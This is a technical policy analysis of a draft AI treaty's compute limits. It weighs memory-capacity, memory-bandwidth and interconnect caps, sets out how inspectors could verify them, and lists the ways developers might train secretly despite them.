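The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, or more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model. The coalition would monitor any run above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the same limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have forbidden it. Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections.

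Under Article VII, the agency's inspectors could check what these chips are doing by working on site, installing cameras, measuring power use and rerunning some of an operator's declared computations. Paragraph 4 would also let the agency restrict the chips themselves. It suggests limits on the links between chips, on operations per second or memory bandwidth, and on numerical precision. The stated purpose of the limits on links, operations and memory bandwidth is "to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". An earlier version, *Article VII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same wording but a different name for the agency. Neither version mentions memory capacity.

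In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues defend only the limit on links between chips. They argue that training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than serving does, so chips with slow links could serve models but not train large ones. They make no such argument for limiting memory bandwidth, and in their notes on another article they write that HBM matters less to AI training than the number of operations per second.

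An agency that used the clause to slow down memory would mostly slow down serving. Cutting an H100's memory bandwidth to a tenth, or 0.335 TB a second, would lower the decode ceiling for a model with 70 billion 1-byte weights from 48 tokens a second to fewer than 5. Training Llama 3 70B at 40% of the chip's rated speed needs at least 0.09 TB a second, so the slower memory could in theory still keep up. Real training programs read much of their data more than once, and Huawei chose its faster memory for training, so training could still slow considerably, though it is unlikely to slow tenfold as decode would.

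Limiting operations per second would have the opposite effect. An H100 slowed to 15% of its computing power would resemble Nvidia's H20, which takes nearly seven times as long as a full H100 to train a model but generates answers at least as fast. The clause therefore lets the agency choose between two limits with opposite effects but gives no guidance on which to use.

The clause also mentions "other prohibited workloads", and the coalition might one day want to stop existing models from doing AI research. A limit on memory bandwidth might help, because slower memory would reduce how much text those models could produce. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable enough for such research to be a serious concern. They also expect monitoring what a finished model does to be much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

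### A threshold that counts memory

No published treaty proposal seems to cap the memory of each chip. The closest is MIRI's April 2026 change to its own draft treaty. The draft originally required operators to register a group of chips based only on its computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a developer could therefore hide thousands of small groups, each below the threshold, and train one model across all of them over the internet. The revised draft also covers any group with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

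In this kind of training, each group usually holds its own copy of the model and trains it independently for long periods between exchanges, so the group's memory limits the size of the model. The H20 has eight times as much memory per unit of computing power as the H100. Under the old definition, a hidden group could have had 106 H20s with 10.2 TB of memory, enough for the training state of a model with about 636 billion weights. The new definition allows only 13, which could hold the state for about 78 billion weights. The new definition changes nothing for H100s, because 16 of them reach both thresholds at once.

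MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model at the scale of the leading ones and requires five times as many groups. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The definition also leaves out the host computer's memory, which can hold most or all of the training state through offloading.

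An operator above the 1,280 GB threshold may still own and run the chips, but must register them and accept monitoring. The threshold only separates large groups of chips from small ones, so inspectors still have to find out whether a large group is training or serving.

### Three ways to write a capacity cap

**A cap on gigabytes per chip** is the simplest rule. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 under a 24 GB cap suggest that it burdens large developers' training less than their serving. A developer can also overcome it by buying more chips, since each adds both memory and computing power. The rule would need a careful definition of a chip, because a manufacturer could replace one large package with two small ones joined by a fast link.

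A cap on **gigabytes per unit of computing power** would prevent that kind of splitting, because two half-size packages have the same ratio as the original. To stop DeepSeek's 2,048 chips from holding even one copy of V3's 10.7 TB training state, a regulator would have to allow less than about 5.2 GB per chip. That is 0.33 GB per 1,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), compared with 5.1 GB for an H100. DeepSeek's decode chips each held about 31 GB of conversations. Under that limit, the company would have needed about 6,200 chips to store the same conversations, instead of about 1,050. A competitor with 4,096 chips would still have had enough memory to train the model.

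The opposite rule, a cap on computing power per gigabyte of memory, would protect serving better. It would push manufacturers towards chips like the H20. But a developer could still train by buying more of these chips, and would have no shortage of memory.

A limit on **total fast memory per linked group** takes full advantage of the difference in size between a finished model and its training state. DeepSeek-V3's weights take 671 GB at 1 byte each, so a group with 1,280 GB would have room left for about 1,700 conversations of the average length DeepSeek reported. The training state would need nine such groups. Extra chips in the same group would count towards its limit, and chips in other groups would help only if the groups could exchange data quickly.

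A capacity cap has two weaknesses. First, a regulator has to set it high enough to serve the largest permitted model, and a group of chips that can hold a large finished model can train a smaller one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take 2.8 TB at 1 byte each, which is also enough memory for the training state of a model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3. Second, companies serve models more efficiently on large groups of chips. DeepSeek's smallest decode group has 320 chips with 25.6 TB of memory in total, more than twice the training state of the model it serves. A cap low enough to stop that group from training the model would force DeepSeek to reorganise its service into much smaller groups.

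| Rule | Workload it burdens more | Does buying more chips defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes per chip | Serving, for large operators; training, for people with only a few chips | Yes |
| Gigabytes per unit of computing power | Serving | Yes |
| Total fast memory per linked group | Training, if the limit is close to the size of the finished model | Only if groups can exchange data quickly |

A group limit would also need a limit on computing power. Cerebras's wafers have so much computing power relative to their memory that a group of them could stay under a low memory limit and still match a large training cluster.

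### Checking how much memory a chip has

The amount of HBM on a chip is easier to verify than most of the chip's other features because the manufacturer fixes it during packaging. The stacks sit on the same base layer as the processor, so an operator cannot add more later, as technicians can with server memory. Inspectors at a packaging plant could count the stacks and multiply by the capacity of each. Scher and colleagues want the agency to monitor HBM production, packaging and testing, which they consider feasible because two or three companies dominate HBM production.

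US rules already include similar checks, such as the stack counts under the 2024 licence exception and the laboratory tests under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips.

Counting stacks is not quite enough, because taller stacks hold more memory in the same area. Inspectors would also need production records, which they could check by X-raying some packages or cutting them open. If they test 300 chips chosen at random and all of them comply, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips break the rule, however many chips there are.

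After packaging, a register could link each chip to its record. The draft treaty requires governments to list the type, location, serial number and connections of every chip in a covered group, and to update the list at least every 90 days. They must also give the agency 14 days' notice before moving a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 methods for monitoring and controlling chips, rates on-site inspections as possible today and chip registers as possible in the near term.

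Inspectors could also test an installed chip by filling its memory with random numbers, then having it compute a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, over parts of the memory that they choose at random. The chip cannot compute the right checksum without the data. The numbers must be random because the operator could otherwise store a short formula that reproduces them. Inspectors would also time the response to detect data fetched from the host. An H100 can read its 80 GB of HBM in 24 milliseconds, but it would need more than a second to fetch the same data from the host over a 64 GB/s link.

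This test shows that a chip has at least a certain amount of memory, but a cap requires proof that it has no more. An operator with an 80 GB chip could install software that reports 24 GB and refuses to store more. The test works best when inspectors already know the true capacity from packaging records. If they fill all of it with random numbers, they can be confident that the operator is storing nothing else there, such as the training state of a secret model.

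### Physical limits and firmware limits

Software cannot raise the physical memory limit of a package with only 24 GB of HBM. Alternatively, a manufacturer could sell an 80 GB chip whose firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) blocks 56 GB of the memory. A regulator could apply a firmware limit to chips already in use and relax it later, but an operator who replaced the firmware would get the memory back. Ansari notes that the H100 checks its firmware for a valid signature, which should stop ordinary customers, but a government might steal the signing key or find a flaw.

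Limits on memory bandwidth, such as the one in Article VII, would probably depend on firmware too. The H100 has counters that record memory accesses, operations and traffic on its links, which inspectors could use to estimate an operator's bandwidth use. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and operators can reach them through firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for measuring a chip's work if the operator is trying to cheat. A regulator could therefore check a physical limit on capacity much more reliably than a limit on how fast an operator runs the memory.

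Physical limits are slower to introduce. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that it would take at least two years to design and test a chip that could serve models but not practically train them, with more time needed for mass production. They warn that the task may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" if the chip has to withstand a capable government. Some chips designed for serving lack operations that the backward pass needs, but a determined developer could approximate those operations or run them on other chips. A ban on training might still work against domestic companies, which have less expertise and more to fear from whistleblowers.

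### Memory outside the package, and chips already installed

A cap on HBM alone would miss the host memory, disks and external stores that make training with little HBM possible. Inspectors would also have to count these and the SRAM inside the processor.

Host memory is much harder to control than HBM. A technician can add modules to a server in minutes, so a correct count could be wrong the next day unless inspectors seal the server or watch it. The draft treaty's provision that governments should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers would help, because most of the memory in a declared building would then belong to AI systems. Disks are a worse target than host memory because companies such as DeepSeek need them during serving to store the caches of earlier conversations.

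A rule on new packages would not affect existing chips, such as the roughly 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a physical cap would gradually take effect as operators replaced their chips. Until then, a regulator could use firmware limits, make operators switch chips off, or limit the total memory of each linked group. The group limit is the easiest to apply, because operators can comply by recabling their chips into smaller groups.

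The treaty would give governments 120 days to find covered groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. It would also count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and ban salvaging components without permission. Without that ban, someone might try to recover HBM stacks from discarded accelerators and use them in new ones.

### Why a memory cap needs a limit on links

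When a chip has too little memory, a developer can split the training state across more chips, which then have to exchange more data. A memory cap therefore does little to stop training unless the links between chips are too slow for the developer to use the extra chips effectively.

Scher and Thiergart worked out a possible limit on links, with fast connections inside pods of 128 H100s and very slow ones between pods. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each pod had a copy of the model and exchanged 812 GB of gradients with the others in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 GB a second. Serving text from the same model needs only about 85 KB a second, even on generous assumptions, which is about 1.5 million times less.

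A developer trying to avoid the limit could reduce this traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which would cut the bandwidth needed to about 13 MB a second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 KB a second, which would make even this training about a hundred times slower. Loading the finished model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the rule would have to allow occasional fast transfers.

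A memory limit could make the link limit stronger. A pod of 128 H100s has 10.2 TB of HBM, enough for the 6.5 TB training state of Llama 3.1 405B, so each pod can train alone and exchange results only occasionally. If each group could hold only 1,280 GB, the developer would have to spread the state over at least six groups and send activations between them for every token. Each token's activations take about 33 KB, so a link of 125 KB a second would carry fewer than four tokens a second, compared with the roughly 2.6 million a second that Meta's training run processed. The finished model would still fit in one group at 1 byte per weight, with about 875 GB left for conversations.

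The strongest case for limiting memory capacity is that the limit would target the low-communication training methods most likely to defeat a limit on links, while leaving room to serve the model. But it works only if the regulator also counts host memory. Sixteen ordinary servers with 1.5 TB each have 24 TB in total, so a group with too little HBM could still keep the whole training state in host memory and train without splitting the model between groups.

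In a project that Scher supervised at MIRI, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training small language models sent about 1 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while serving text sent around 10 KB a second. Generating images reached about 700 KB a second, below their proposed limit of 1 MB a second. They then tried DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for many steps before the two combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which their monitor easily detected. Under a hard limit of 1 MB a second, moving 100 GB would take about 28 hours, compared with nearly four months for 10 TB, so low-communication training would undo much of the limit's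 effect. The test used only four GPUs and small models, so it is weak evidence about large clusters. The monitor also ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify its reports.

The treaty's definition of a linked group is much looser than these limits. One of its several tests for whether chips belong to the same group is a connection speed of 25 gigabits (about 3 GB) a second, which is 25,000 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest. An operator could therefore split a cluster into groups whose links to each other stay below that speed but still carry far more data than serving needs. The definition also covers chips that work together over slower links, but inspectors would have to detect this.

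Enforcing a link limit could mean installing slower network equipment, which inspectors can see but operators can replace. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals, to prevent hidden connections. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest a more permanent method that uses encrypted connections between chips to let regulators verify and limit how many chips can work together. They caution that protection against tampering needs more research and that new hardware takes a long time to become widespread.

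### Training that looks like serving

Link and memory limits work best against pre-training, the stage in which a developer trains all of a model's weights on a large body of text. They work less well against reinforcement learning, because most of its computing can go into generating attempts at tasks. A chip generating attempts looks much like one serving customers, since both hold weights and KV caches in memory and send out similar amounts of text. Groups of chips can also generate attempts independently, so slow links between them matter little.

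Reinforcement learning creates some unusual traffic because the chips that generate attempts need the new weights after each update, whereas a company serving a finished model loads its weights only occasionally. Sending V3's 671 GB of weights over a link of 1 MB a second would take nearly eight days. A developer could update the weights less often, though this would hurt learning somewhat, or send only the changes, compressed.

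Fine-tuning can need even less memory and traffic. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. The model adds the output of the thin matrices to the output of the original matrix. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix contains about 67 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 contain about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many.

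If the same ratio held throughout Llama 3 70B, the added weights would number about 280 million, with a training state of roughly 4 GB. The frozen model takes 141 GB, so one B200 could hold both, with more than 40 GB left for activations. Training all the weights would take six B200s. Anyone allowed enough memory to serve the model could therefore also fine-tune it this way. If several machines shared the work, each would send about 0.55 GB of gradients per step instead of 141 GB. Sending 0.55 GB would take about nine minutes at 1 MB a second.

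Developers can also do ordinary fine-tuning inside a single pod, without using the slow links. A pod of 128 H100s, which is large enough to serve Llama 3.1 405B efficiently, would perform 10²³ operations in about 23 days at 40% of its rated speed. That is the draft treaty's limit for further training of an existing model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning and LoRA as open problems for link limits, but one of their proposals for a different problem might help. A verifier could keep approved models on a trusted server and check every set of weights before it enters a pod. Chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning would repeatedly need new weights, which the verifier would notice. The check would not catch a developer who fine-tuned a model entirely inside the pod, so inspectors would still need to examine what the chips were computing.
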